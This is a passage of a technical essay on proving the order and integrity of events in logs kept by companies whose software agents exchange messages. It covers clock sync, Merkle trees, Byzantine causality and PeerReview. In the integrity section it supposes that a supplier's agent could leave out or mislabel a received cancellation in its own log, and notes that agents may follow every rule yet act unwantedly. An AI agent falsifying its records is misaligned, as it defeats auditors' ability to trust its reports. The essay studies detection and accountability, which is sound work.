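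For example, when the order arrives, the supplier's clock reads 09:59:56.2, but the message carries a timestamp of 10:00:00.0 and a counter of 0. The supplier uses the later time and raises the counter to 1.

| Event | What happened | Timestamp in the log | Range after correction | Hybrid timestamp (*l*, *c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Retailer sends order | 10:00:00.0 | 10:00:00.0 | (10:00:00.0, 0) |
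| S1 | Supplier receives order | 09:59:56.2 | 10:00:00.0 to 10:00:00.4 | (10:00:00.0, 1) |
| R2 | Retailer sends cancellation | 10:00:03.0 | 10:00:03.0 | (10:00:03.0, 0) |
| S2 | Supplier receives cancellation | 09:59:59.2 | 10:00:03.0 to 10:00:03.4 | (10:00:03.0, 1) |
| S3 | Supplier requests payment | 10:00:01.0 | 10:00:04.8 to 10:00:05.2 | (10:00:03.0, 2) |
| B1 | Bank receives payment request | 10:00:05.2 | 10:00:05.2 | (10:00:05.2, 0) |
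| B2 | Bank pays $480,000 | 10:00:06.0 | 10:00:06.0 | (10:00:06.0, 0) |

Sorting by *l*, and then by *c* when events have the same *l*, gives the true order of all seven events despite the supplier's slow clock. The method guarantees that if one event happened before another, the first has the smaller hybrid timestamp. It also keeps *l* within the largest disagreement between the participants' clocks, so the timestamp still gives an approximate time of day. For example, the payment request's *l* is 10:00:03.0, two seconds before the true time.

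A smaller hybrid timestamp, like a smaller Lamport number, doesn't prove that an event came first, even though S1 and R2 came out in the right order here. The method is also vulnerable to a fast clock. If the supplier's clock were an hour fast, its payment request would push the bank's *l* forward by an hour too. A participant can guard against this by rejecting messages whose *l* is too far ahead of its own clock.

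### Deliberate clock errors

A supplier that wanted to escape blame would gain little by setting its clock back four seconds, because the investigator could find the error from the messages. Changing a single timestamp might work better.

Suppose other messages have already shown that the supplier's clock is 3.8 to 4.2 seconds slow. The supplier changes the logged time of its payment request from 10:00:01.0 to 09:59:58.2, one second before its log shows the cancellation arriving. After correction, the request appears to have left between 10:00:02.0 and 10:00:02.4, before the retailer canceled, and to have taken about three seconds to reach the bank. That delay is suspicious if the supplier's other messages took a fraction of a second, but networks do sometimes delay messages. A sender can't credibly claim to have sent a message after the recipient received it, but it can claim to have sent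 it earlier and blame the network. An internal record, such as a manager's approval, is even easier to backdate because nobody outside the company received it.

Heinzl and Nissl warn that forged timestamps can be perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't prove that a log is genuine. They audited 38 papers on detectors that use graphs of recorded activity. Twenty-eight of the papers assumed the evidence was trustworthy or excluded tampering from consideration. None of the 38 specified which of a detector's conclusions would still hold if someone deleted, delayed or forged records.

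Outsiders can also change a computer's clock without breaking into it. Many NTP installations don't authenticate the server's replies, so an attacker on the network can alter them. Network Time Security, a standard from 2020, lets the computer check that a reply came from the right server and wasn't changed, but an attacker can still delay the reply. Under NTP's formula, delaying it by eight seconds shifts the computer's estimate of the time by four seconds. A computer can reject a reply that took that long, but small delays are harder to notice. Authentication also doesn't help if the server's own clock is wrong or if the computer's operator sets the clock by hand.

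Roughtime, which Google introduced in 2016, can produce evidence against a dishonest time server. A computer sends a random value to one server, which signs that value together with the time and a margin of error. The computer then combines the reply with a new random value and sends a fingerprint of the result to a second server. Because the second request is built from the first reply, the second reply must be later than the first. If its time is earlier by more than the margins allow, the computer has signed proof it can show to others that at least one of the servers was wrong. Roughtime's margins are commonly a second or more, so it can expose a clock that is an hour off but can't order messages a fraction of a second apart.

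A company can also get an outside timestamp for a record by sending the record's fingerprint to a time-stamping service, which signs it with the current time. This shows that the record existed by then, but not when the company wrote it or whether it is true. To show that the record is no older than a certain time, the company can include in it something nobody could have predicted, such as a newly published random number. Together, the two methods show that the record was written between two known times. They are most useful when a contract requires the company to get the timestamp promptly, because otherwise it can wait until it knows which version of events suits it.

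Even without such a service, an investigator may find time anchors, events in the evidence whose time is known from an independent source. If an agent runs on a rented model, the model vendor's log can provide them. If the supplier's log records a decision at 10:00:01.0 and the vendor's log records the matching call four seconds later, the investigator has a second estimate of the supplier's clock error, from a company outside the dispute. The vendor's clock needs checking too, and the vendor may have its own interests if the model's behavior is in question.

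If someone changes a file's recorded modification time, it may no longer match the computer's separate activity log. But Heinzl and Nissl note that ordinary operations can also cause a mismatch by preserving old file times, so an investigator has to rule those out before calling it tampering.

### The Flash Crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

US stock markets have gone further than most industries in recording events across competing companies. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index had fallen about 9 percent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, and the futures market regulator published their account almost five months later. It emphasized a mutual fund company's automated program, which sold 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion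 without regard to price. In 2015, US prosecutors accused a London trader of contributing to the crash by placing orders he intended to cancel. Even with years to study the trades, investigators could still disagree about the cause.

In 2010, regulators had no single record of orders across the markets. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes separate audit trails for stocks and options, and a system for requesting trading data from brokers. Regulators had to convert the records to a common format and match them. Some records shared no identifying field, or had fields that weren't detailed enough, so staff might have to link them by hand. The process was slow and prone to error.

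Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a rule that would require the exchanges to build one record of all orders in US stocks and listed options. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges declared the Consolidated Audit Trail complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

The system links records mainly by identifiers. When one broker routes an order to another, both report the event with the same routing number. The central system matches the two reports, follows the order from firm to firm, and gives the chain a single number. An investigator rebuilding vector clocks must match sent and received messages in the same way. Firms report by the next morning and then have a few days to correct errors. If one firm omits an event that the other reported, the other firm's report remains unmatched and can be followed up.

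The plan also generally requires brokers' clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of the national time standard and exchanges' clocks to be within 100 microseconds, with a one-second limit for orders that people handle manually. EU rules that took effect in 2018 set limits of 100 microseconds for high-frequency traders and the fastest exchanges, one millisecond for most other electronic trading, and one second for trades by voice or by hand.

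Two US brokers can both comply with the clock rules and still have clocks 100 milliseconds apart. Their timestamps therefore reliably show which of two events came first only if the events are more than 100 milliseconds apart, which is a long time in automated trading. For two high-frequency traders under the EU limit, the events need to be only 200 microseconds apart. When events are closer together than these limits, investigators have to rely on links between orders or on the sequence in which a single exchange processed them.

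### Cost, privacy and the SEC's new proposal

The audit trail has cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC estimated annual costs of about $55.8 million, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. The system was planned for about 14.6 trillion records a year but took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

Brokers and exchanges have fought over who should pay. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 funding arrangement. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the main reason was that the SEC hadn't adequately justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. The SEC then approved a two-year arrangement that splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange or regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Opponents went back to court in March 2026.

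Another lawsuit, a class action in Texas, disputes the SEC's authority to require the system at all. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from the trade group SIFMA, also criticizes the system's privacy and data security. A single database of everyone's orders is attractive to hackers, and critics object to the government monitoring investors it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing.

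The SEC argues that the system is needed because trading is fast and spread over many venues, and no other source shows regulators individual orders across all of them. It has responded to the privacy objection mostly by removing personal information. In 2020 it dropped the requirement to collect social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers, and in 2025 it exempted US investors' names, addresses and birth years. In January 2026 it allowed the exchanges to delete much of what they had already collected. Regulators now have to use older systems, including requests to brokers, to find out who placed an order.

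On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule and run the audit trail itself. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that Congress would fund the system, and that exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data directly to the SEC. The 50-millisecond limit would apply to most clocks, and the one-second limit to clocks used only for manual orders and for reports that divide trades among accounts. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years.

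Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that SIFMA supports the plan. Direct control would address complaints about how the exchanges run and fund the system, but people who object to government surveillance may like it even less. As of early December 2026, the existing system is still in place, and comments are due by January 25, 2027.

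### What agents could borrow from the markets

The 50-millisecond limit would be enough for many dealings between agents. If every company in the dispute had met it, no two clocks would have differed by more than 100 milliseconds, half the 200 milliseconds a message took. Sorting the logs by timestamp would then have placed the sending of each message before its receipt, and the payment request after the cancellation. Ordinary NTP can keep clocks within this limit at little cost.

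Regular clock checks would also help if companies kept the results, because an investigator could then use measured errors instead of inferring them from messages. A company could falsify its results, so the messages would still be worth comparing.

Having both the sender and the receiver report each message may be even more useful. If the retailer's and the supplier's agents gave each message a shared number and promptly reported it to a third party, the supplier couldn't leave out the cancellation unnoticed, because the retailer's report would have no match. Two companies could still agree to hide a message, and the method wouldn't cover anything an agent learned from a web page.

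The institution behind the audit trail would be harder to copy. The SEC can compel a known set of registered firms to report a fixed list of events, but no comparable regulator oversees the retailer, the supplier and the bank together. Agents also exchange free text that may contain prices, plans and customer details, so a central store of their messages could expose more than a list of trades does.

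The audit trail covers stocks and listed options but not futures, which the mutual fund company sold in 2010. An investigator of a similar crash would still have to combine the trail with another regulator's records.

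## Logs that reveal alteration, from 1991

A company that wants an outside timestamp for a record has to trust the service that signs it. If a supplier paid the service to backdate a document, the signature would not reveal it. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a way to make false dates hard to produce even if the service helps the forger. They started from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to change the record without leaving signs. A digital file can be changed without leaving such signs, so they linked the timestamps to one another.

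### Linked timestamps

As with an ordinary time-stamping service, the customer sends only the document's fingerprint. The service returns a signed certificate containing a sequence number, the time, the customer's identity number and the fingerprint. The certificate also contains the time, identity number and fingerprint from the previous request, and a fingerprint of the links in the previous certificate. When the next request arrives, the service tells the customer who made that request.

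Suppose the retailer holds certificate number 500 and someone doubts its date. The doubter can ask customer 501 for the next certificate, which should contain the retailer's fingerprint, then ask customer 502, and so on. The service can't backdate a document, because other customers already hold the certificates that would have to contain its fingerprint. It can't postdate one either, because the certificate would have to include requests that the service hasn't received yet. The only way to cheat is to prepare a false chain of certificates longer than the doubter is willing to check.

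This works only if customers keep their certificates. Haber and Stornetta offered a version that links each request to several later ones, so anyone who doubts a timestamp needs to find only one of those later customers. They also proposed a scheme with no central service, in which the document's fingerprint selects participants at random and each of them signs it with the current time. If half the participants were willing to lie and each timestamp needed 100 signatures, a forger would have to try about 10³⁰ versions of a document to find one that selected only liars. But the scheme needs many participants to answer each request promptly.

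The company Surety has used linked timestamps since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes 2018 photographs of Haber with Surety's then-current fingerprint in *The New York Times*. Anyone inserting a backdated document into the chain would also have to change the printed newspapers.

The links depend on the fingerprint function rather than on signatures. A chain of certificates held by independent customers can therefore still show the order of requests, even if the signature schemes that came under suspicion in December 2026 turn out to be broken. If the fingerprint function starts to look weak, a customer can have an old certificate stamped again using a stronger function. The new timestamp shows that the certificate existed before anyone could have forged it.

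### Rewriting the cancellation

A company can link the entries of its own log in the same way, which makes the log a hash chain. The supplier's three entries in the dispute would give three chain values:

- C1 is the fingerprint of S1 (order received).
- C2 is the fingerprint of C1 and S2 (cancellation received) together.
- C3 is the fingerprint of C2 and S3 (payment requested) together.

Suppose the supplier's agent sends C3 to the bank along with its payment request. Later, the supplier changes S2 to record that it received a question about delivery. This changes C2, C3 and every later value, but not C1. When the investigator recalculates the chain from the supplier's log, the new C3 doesn't match the bank's copy. The investigator can then tell that one of the first three entries has changed, but not which one.

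If the supplier had kept all the values to itself, it could have recalculated the whole chain unnoticed. The outside copy also has to leave the company early enough. Haber and Stornetta suggested that a business could list the fingerprints of each day's documents and have the list stamped at the end of the day. They argued that this protects many business documents because nobody knows at the time which ones will turn out to be incriminating. But in the dispute, the supplier could have rewritten its entry later that day, before the list was stamped.

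### Logs that survive a break-in

An intruder who takes over a company's computer usually wants to remove the traces from its log. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a hash chain with a secret key that changes after every entry:

1. Before the first entry, the machine shares a secret key with a trusted server elsewhere.
2. For each entry, the machine extends the hash chain and uses the current key to calculate a tag for the new chain value. The tag works like a signature, except that the same secret key makes it and checks it.
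3. The machine replaces the key with the key's own fingerprint and erases the old key.

An intruder who arrives after entry 100 finds the key for entry 101. Nobody can work backwards from a fingerprint, so the intruder can't recover the earlier keys. If the intruder changes entry 60, its tag no longer matches, and they can't make a new one. The trusted server still has the first key, so it can calculate the others and find the mismatch. This property is called forward security. But an intruder who gets in just before the machine erases a key can still change the latest entry undetected.

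The intruder has the current key and can calculate every later one, so they can write any number of false new entries. Schneier and Kelsey call this the primary limitation of their method. If the break-in left no trace, the intruder could keep writing normal entries, or stage a fake break-in hours later so that investigators get the time wrong.

The intruder can also cut off the end of the log, where the evidence of the break-in is likely to be. Schneier and Kelsey's machine registers each log with the server at the start, so the intruder can't delete the whole log unnoticed. When the machine closes a log, it writes a final entry and erases the key, so a shortened copy has no valid ending. But while the log is still open, a log cut from 100 entries to 90 looks the same as one that never got past 90. Ma and Tsudik noted in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008) that the server will miss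 this unless it knows how many entries to expect. They also showed that checking only the latest tag isn't enough. The intruder can change entry 95, rebuild the chain and make a valid tag for entry 101, and the mismatch at entry 95 goes unnoticed until someone checks that entry.

Ma and Tsudik address this by merging each new tag into a single running tag and erasing the separate ones. The intruder then finds only the running tag for all 100 entries and can't work out what that tag was at entry 90. But checking one entry requires checking the whole log.

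Forward security is now available in ordinary software. The logging program syslog-ng offers it as a module, described in its *secure-logging* manual page. It protects a company against intruders but does much less to protect customers against the company, which owns the machine and could keep the first key instead of erasing it. Kelsey acknowledged this problem in a message quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), saying that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

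### A Merkle tree of eight entries

Hash chains are slow to check because an investigator has to go through every entry between an old one and a recent chain value to connect the two. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this much faster.

Suppose the supplier's log has eight entries, the three from the dispute followed by five about other orders. F1 is the fingerprint of entry 1, F1-2 is the fingerprint of F1 and F2 together, and so on up to the root, F1-8, which summarizes the whole log.

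```
                     F1-8
              /                \
          F1-4                  F5-8
         /    \                /    \
     F1-2      F3-4        F5-6      F7-8
     /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
    F1  F2    F3  F4      F5  F6    F7  F8
```

To prove that the cancellation (entry 2) is in the log, the supplier hands over the entry and three fingerprints: F1, F3-4 and F5-8. The investigator calculates F2 from the entry, combines it with F1 to get F1-2, combines that with F3-4 to get F1-4, and combines that with F5-8 to get F1-8. If the result matches a root that the investigator got from someone else, the entry was in the log when the supplier calculated that root. This is an inclusion proof, and it doesn't reveal the other seven entries.

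*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification for public logs of website certificates, gives exact rules for such trees. Before computing a fingerprint, a log adds one byte to the front of an entry and a different byte to the front of a pair of fingerprints, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log extends a shorter one without changing it. Suppose the bank received a checkpoint with the payment request, meaning a signed statement of the log's size and root at that moment. The log had three entries then, so its root was the fingerprint of F1-2 and F3 together. To connect that root to the root for eight entries, the supplier provides F1-2, F3, F4 and F5-8. The investigator does two calculations:

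- F1-2 and F3 together should give the root in the bank's checkpoint.
- F3 and F4 give F3-4, adding F1-2 gives F1-4, and adding F5-8 should give the new root.

Both calculations use the same F1-2 and F3, so if both results match, the first three entries are the same in both logs. If the supplier had rewritten the cancellation, F1-2 would have changed, and no single value of it would fit both the new log and the bank's checkpoint.

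### How the proofs grow

An inclusion proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most log₂ *n* fingerprints, rounded up, and a consistency proof needs at most one more. Doubling the log therefore raises each maximum by one fingerprint. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) reports that proofs for an agent log with 10,000 entries take 448 bytes, or 14 fingerprints of 32 bytes each. Zhang concedes that someone with full control of the machine can still change entries and rebuild the tree.

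In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach tested a similar tree on 80 million log entries, made by replaying four million entries from 13 university servers 20 times. Proving that a randomly chosen entry was in the log took about 3 kilobytes. A hash chain would have needed an average of 40 million fingerprints, or 800 megabytes.

Their program added 1,750 entries a second on one processor core while signing a new root each time. Signing took most of the processing time, and they estimated that the program could add 10,500 entries a second if another machine did the signing. It could produce 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent entries but only 32 a second for entries from anywhere in the log, because it had to read older entries from disk. That is still enough for an investigator who wants a few hundred old entries.

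A log reveals alteration only if someone checks it. Crosby and Wallach stress that if a log's operator knows nobody will ever check a particular root, it can tamper with the entries that only that root protects. In their design, customers pass each signed root to independent auditors immediately, before the operator can persuade the customers to keep quiet. They assume that at least one auditor is honest.

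### Companies that hold one another's fingerprints

Companies can also act as outsiders for one another. Maniatis and Baker proposed in *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (2002) that organizations that don't trust each other regularly record one another's latest fingerprints in their own logs. Schneier and Kelsey had sketched a similar exchange in 1998, using electronic wallets as the example.

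When the retailer sends its latest fingerprint, it includes a proof that its log extends the version the supplier last saw. The supplier adds the fingerprint to its own log and returns a receipt proving that the supplier's next fingerprint depends on the retailer's. Everything the retailer's fingerprint covers must have been logged before the supplier added that fingerprint and anything after it. The retailer can prove this order without relying on either company's clock, even if the supplier goes out of business.

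Suppose the two companies exchange fingerprints in both directions at 9:55 and 10:05. The supplier's payment request follows the 9:55 exchange in its log, so it came after everything the retailer had logged by then. The supplier's 10:05 fingerprint covers the request, so the request came before anything the retailer logged after receiving that fingerprint. The retailer's cancellation came two seconds before the request, within the same ten minutes, so the exchanges can't show which came first.

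Ten minutes is precise enough for some other questions, such as whether a record was backdated. If the supplier writes a manager's approval at 11:00 and dates it 9:30, the 9:55 fingerprint won't cover it.

More frequent exchanges narrow the interval but require more computation. In Maniatis and Baker's tests, each computer updated its log every second and exchanged fingerprints with every other participant every ten minutes. With up to 1,000 participants, this used 2 to 8 percent of the processing power of a PC-grade server of the time. The work grows in proportion to the number of participants.

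For the dispute, it would be simpler to attach fingerprints to the messages the agents already send. The cancellation would carry a fingerprint of the retailer's log up to that point, the supplier would record it in S2, and the payment request would carry the fingerprint C3 to the bank. The fingerprints would then link the cancellation to the payment request in the same order as the vector clocks. Maniatis and Baker name Lamport's logical clocks as their main inspiration. The supplier couldn't later remove the cancellation without contradicting the bank's copy of C3. An investigator would still need the supplier's entries, because C3 is just a string of characters. A supplier that kept two versions of its log could also show each partner a different one.

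### Integrity and completeness

All these methods protect a log's integrity. They can show that an entry hasn't changed since an outsider received a fingerprint covering it. Integrity is separate from completeness, which means that the log has an entry for every event it is supposed to record.

With Crosby and Wallach's tree, the supplier can prove that it has handed over every entry with a particular label, such as an order number, without revealing its dealings with other customers. This works if each fingerprint in the tree also covers the labels below it. It would stop the supplier from withholding an entry, but only if the supplier had written and labeled that entry correctly.

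This method wouldn't help if the supplier's agent had never logged the cancellation. Its log would contain an order and then a payment request, every fingerprint would be correct, and the bank's copy of the chain value would match. The retailer's log would show that it sent a cancellation, but the supplier could say that it never arrived. The agent could also have logged the cancellation as a question about delivery from the start. The 1.8 seconds before it requested payment are too short for a person to falsify a record but may be long enough for software.

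*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reports separate measurements of integrity and completeness for a system that seals records of agents' work with signatures, timestamps and a Merkle tree. The system detected all three kinds of tampering in the tests. It also recorded every expected call to a model or tool, but its completeness score averaged 0.652 out of 1 over ten scenarios because it didn't yet capture some other kinds of event.

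## Participants who lie about what they sent and when, from 1995

A hash chain preserves what a company wrote, even if the entry was false from the start. Vector clocks have a similar weakness, because each participant reports its own counters and the others copy them.

### The supplier's false vector clock

In the dispute, the supplier's payment request should carry (2,3,0). Suppose the supplier sends (1,2,0) instead, as if it had never received the cancellation and the request were its second event. The request then looks concurrent with the cancellation, which has (2,0,0). The bank follows the rules, but it starts from the supplier's numbers, so it records (1,2,1) for the request's arrival and (1,2,2) for the payment. In the bank's log, the payment also looks concurrent with the cancellation.

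*Signed Vector Timestamps* (Smith and Tygar, 1993) traces research on such lies to Smith's thesis proposal of October 1991. Smith and Tygar propose that each participant sign its own counter. The retailer would sign a 1 with the order and a 2 with the cancellation. The supplier then couldn't claim to have seen a third event at the retailer, such as a confirmation, because it would have no signed 3. But it could still attach the signed 1 from the order to its payment request.

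Smith and Tygar (1994), in *Security and Privacy for Partial Order Time*, call this trick malicious backdating. In their example, a client asks a broker to buy many shares, which will push up the price. The broker first buys some for himself and attaches a vector clock he saved before the request arrived, so his purchase doesn't appear to come after it.

A participant can also make an event seem to have happened later than it did. Someone about to publish an announcement could give a friend an early copy, along with the counter value the announcement will carry. The friend can trade on the news before everyone else, and the trade will appear to follow publication.

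### Forgery and denial

*Preventing denial and forgery of causal relationships in distributed systems* (Reiter and Gong, 1993) distinguishes two kinds of attack. Forgery makes it look as if one event could have influenced another when it couldn't. Denial hides a real possibility of influence, as the supplier's (1,2,0) does. Reiter and Gong expanded the analysis in a 1995 journal article.

According to Smith and Tygar, Reiter and Gong proposed three protocols for a participant that has received two messages and wants to know whether the sending of one happened before the sending of the other:

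- Every message carries a signed record of all the messages that came before it. This limits forgery, but the supplier could leave the cancellation out of its record.
- Before sending a new message, a participant waits for acknowledgements of all its earlier ones.
- A trusted server relays every message and puts them all in a single order.

Waiting for acknowledgements would help in the dispute if the retailer also notified the bank. The retailer's agent could tell the bank it was canceling, wait 0.4 seconds for the bank's acknowledgement, and then send the cancellation to the supplier. Any payment request that the cancellation could have influenced would reach the bank after the retailer's notice, whatever vector clock the supplier attached, so the bank's agent could refuse to pay.

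The bank still couldn't tell whether the supplier had seen the cancellation, because a request sent earlier might also arrive after the notice. Smith and Tygar object that waiting and relaying change the order in which messages arrive and don't accurately show when two events are unconnected.

### Why no method catches every lie

Misra and Kshemkalyani (2025), in *Byzantine-tolerant detection of causality*, proved that no method can always determine the happened-before relation if even one participant may be dishonest. They make three main assumptions:

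- Messages can take any length of time and computers can run at any speed, so a missing reply proves nothing.
- A dishonest participant can invent, hide or reorder events and can conspire with others, but it can't impersonate anyone.
- An honest participant has to determine correctly, for each of its own events, which other events happened before it.

A method can miss a real link between two events (a false negative) or report one that doesn't exist (a false positive).

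Missed links are provably unavoidable. The path from the cancellation to the bank runs through two events inside the supplier, which received the cancellation and then requested payment. Only the supplier sees the order of those events. If it hides the first or swaps them, the retailer and the bank have the same evidence as if an honest supplier had requested payment before the cancellation arrived, so no method can give the right answer in both cases from that evidence.

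Misra and Kshemkalyani's main proof uses a result about consensus, the problem of getting all honest participants to agree on one value. In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic method can guarantee consensus if messages can take any length of time and even one participant might crash. Misra and Kshemkalyani argue that always determining the happened-before relation correctly would require identifying the dishonest participants and working out what they really did. Honest participants who could do that could also guarantee consensus, which the 1985 result rules out.

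Even if the bank knew the supplier was dishonest, it couldn't tell whether the supplier had hidden a real link or there had never been one.

Cryptography prevents many invented links but no missed ones. Misra and Kshemkalyani have the sender encrypt each message and broadcast it to all the participants, who can confirm who sent it, but only the intended recipients can read it. A dishonest sender could still broadcast gibberish, and an accomplice could treat it as a real message. The broadcast also works only if fewer than a third of the participants are dishonest, so with just the retailer, the supplier and the bank, it couldn't tolerate even one liar.

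Hash chains don't change the result, because a dishonest participant can compute correct hashes for a false history. A participant can also freely invent or hide an event that involves no message, because others may have no evidence of it.

Misra and Kshemkalyani proved, however, that a method can always detect the link between two events if some path between them passes only through honest participants. Nobody can be sure which participants are honest, but companies can add paths that avoid the one with the most to gain from lying, as the retailer does by notifying the bank directly.

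A known limit on how long messages take would also help. *Detecting Causality in the Presence of Byzantine Processes* (Misra and Kshemkalyani, 2023) proved that with such a limit, participants can determine the order of events even if some of them lie. The internet doesn't guarantee one. For programs that share memory, as agents do when they read and write the same files, *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* lists the effect of dishonest participants as an open question.

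### PeerReview

No method can catch every lie, but a system can make many of them provable. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed one for networks that span several organizations. It works as follows:

1. Each participant logs the messages it sends and receives, along with its software's other inputs and outputs. The log numbers its entries and links them in a hash chain.
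2. With every message, the sender includes a signed commitment. This contains the number of the log entry for that message and the chain value up to that entry. The sender also includes the previous chain value, so the recipient can check that the entry contains this message.
3. The recipient logs the message and returns an acknowledgement with its own signed commitment, which covers the entry for the receipt.
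4. Everyone who receives a participant's commitments forwards them to that participant's auditors, who are other participants in the network. The auditors request the log entries that connect the commitments and check that they all belong to one chain.
5. The auditors run a reference copy of the participant's software on the logged inputs and compare the results with the logged outputs.
6. If a participant doesn't acknowledge a message or hand over its log, the others challenge it and treat it as suspect until it responds.

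PeerReview distinguishes between suspecting a participant and exposing it. Exposure requires proof that anyone can check, and an honest participant can never be exposed. An honest participant may be suspected because of a slow network, but it can clear itself by responding. If a participant breaks the rules in a way that affects an honest one, it or an accomplice is eventually exposed or permanently suspected. This guarantee assumes that signatures can't be forged, that messages between honest participants eventually get through, and that each participant has at least one honest auditor.

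Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a network file system, a peer-to-peer email system and a system for distributing data to many recipients. Signing added a fixed delay to each message, noticeable only when messages were short and traveled over a local network. Guaranteeing that auditors eventually catch every detectable fault requires extra traffic that grows with the square of the number of participants, which limited the system to hundreds of participants. If a high probability of detection is enough, the extra traffic per participant grows only logarithmically, and the system can be much larger.

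Three companies wouldn't notice this overhead. They might object more to the audits, because the supplier would have to show its auditors a log that includes its dealings with other customers. The audits also happen after the event. Haeberlen and colleagues say accountability alone isn't enough when a fault does irreversible harm, such as when a cash machine pays out money. The bank's $480,000 might be just as hard to recover.

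### Replaying a language model

Checking a log by replay works only if the software is deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and even with the randomness turned off, small differences in how the hardware does its calculations can change the answer. If an auditor reran the supplier's agent and it didn't request payment, the log could still be true. The auditor might also be unable to get the same version of the model, especially if a vendor has retired it.

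The supplier could log the model's answers as outside inputs, and an auditor could then replay only the ordinary software around the model. This would show whether the software handled the logged answers correctly, but not whether the model gave those answers. Haeberlen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. To detect the false report, an auditor needs another source, such as a second weather station. For a rented model, that source could be the vendor's log.

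Auditors can also check a log against fixed rules without replaying anything. Haeberlen and colleagues mention an earlier storage service, CATS, that worked this way. A rule against requesting payment for a canceled order would also work for an agent, however it made its decision. But someone has to write the rules in advance, and an agent can follow all of them and still behave in a way nobody wanted.

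The signed commitments cover what the agent sent and received and don't depend on replay, so they work as well for a language model as for a file server.

### Two entries numbered 2

Suppose the three companies use signed commitments. Leaving out entries for the acknowledgements themselves, the supplier could handle the cancellation in four ways:

| What the supplier does | What it signs for the retailer | What it signs for the bank | What the signatures prove |
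|---|---|---|---|
| Logs everything honestly | Entry 2: cancellation received | Entry 3: payment requested | The supplier logged the cancellation before the request |
| Keeps two histories | Entry 2: cancellation received | Entry 2: payment requested | The supplier equivocated |
| Acknowledges late | Entry 3: cancellation received | Entry 2: payment requested | The supplier logged the request before the cancellation |
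| Never acknowledges | Nothing about the cancellation | Entry 2: payment requested | Nothing about the cancellation |

A supplier that stamps its request (1,2,0) also claims that the request was its second event. If it has already acknowledged the cancellation to the retailer as entry 2, it has signed two different chain values for the same position. An honest participant never does this, so the two signatures together prove that the supplier was dishonest, and anyone with its public key can check them.

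The supplier could try numbering the request 3 and putting something harmless in entry 2. PeerReview's messages include the previous chain value, so the request would arrive with the value for the false entry 2, and the bank would again hold a value that contradicts the retailer's copy. If the request came several entries later, the investigator would need the entries in between to show the contradiction, and the supplier might refuse to hand them over.

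The retailer and the bank never exchange messages in the dispute, so someone has to bring their copies together. PeerReview does this automatically by sending commitments to auditors.

The two signatures prove that the supplier equivocated, but not which entry came first. It could have signed the payment request as entry 2, then carelessly or dishonestly used the same number for the cancellation. The clocks can help establish the order. If the supplier acknowledged the cancellation at once, the retailer received the acknowledgement at 10:00:03.4. A payment request sent before that acknowledgement would have taken at least 1.8 seconds to reach the bank, whereas the other messages took 0.2 seconds.

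An innocent company might also sign two entries with the same number, for example after restoring its log from an old backup. If the supplier used one of the signature schemes that came under suspicion in December 2026, it can now argue that someone else worked out its key.

### An acknowledgement that never comes

If the supplier never acknowledges the cancellation, it can leave the cancellation out of its log without contradicting anything it signed. An investigator then can't tell from the three logs whether the network lost the message, the supplier suppressed it, or the retailer invented it after the dispute began.

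Under PeerReview, the retailer can resend the cancellation through the supplier's auditors, and the supplier remains under suspicion until it acknowledges the message. But the supplier needs to stall for only a few seconds. It can log its payment request as entry 2 and its acknowledgment of the cancellation as entry 3, which ends the suspicion and keeps its log consistent. PeerReview can't expose the stalling because messages between honest participants sometimes arrive late too.

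Some newer designs for agents therefore require proof of receipt. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) accepts a claim that a message was received only if the receiver signed a receipt for it. A successful network delivery or an entry in the sender's log isn't enough. The receipt also has to clearly identify the right message. *Automatic Methods for Analyzing Non-Repudiation Protocols with an Active Intruder* (2007) requires evidence to identify both the exchange and the message, so that nobody can reuse a receipt from another order.

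### Why a fair exchange needs a third party

The supplier has no reason to sign a receipt that may cost it $480,000. Computer scientists call an exchange fair if both sides get what they were promised or neither does. Here the supplier would get the message and the retailer would get a receipt for it. If the retailer sends the message first, the supplier can read it and refuse to sign. If the supplier signs first, the retailer has a receipt for a message it may never send.

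Breaking the exchange into smaller steps doesn't solve the problem, because at some step one side has everything it needs before the other does and can stop there. In 1980, Even and Yacobi made a similar argument about signing contracts. In 1999, Pagnia and Gärtner proved more generally that two parties who don't trust each other can't guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party. Without one, they can still use a protocol with a weaker guarantee, such as one that leaves a small chance of successful cheating.

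Zhou and Gollmann published a protocol in 1996 that gives the third party only a small job. Applied to the cancellation, it would work like this:

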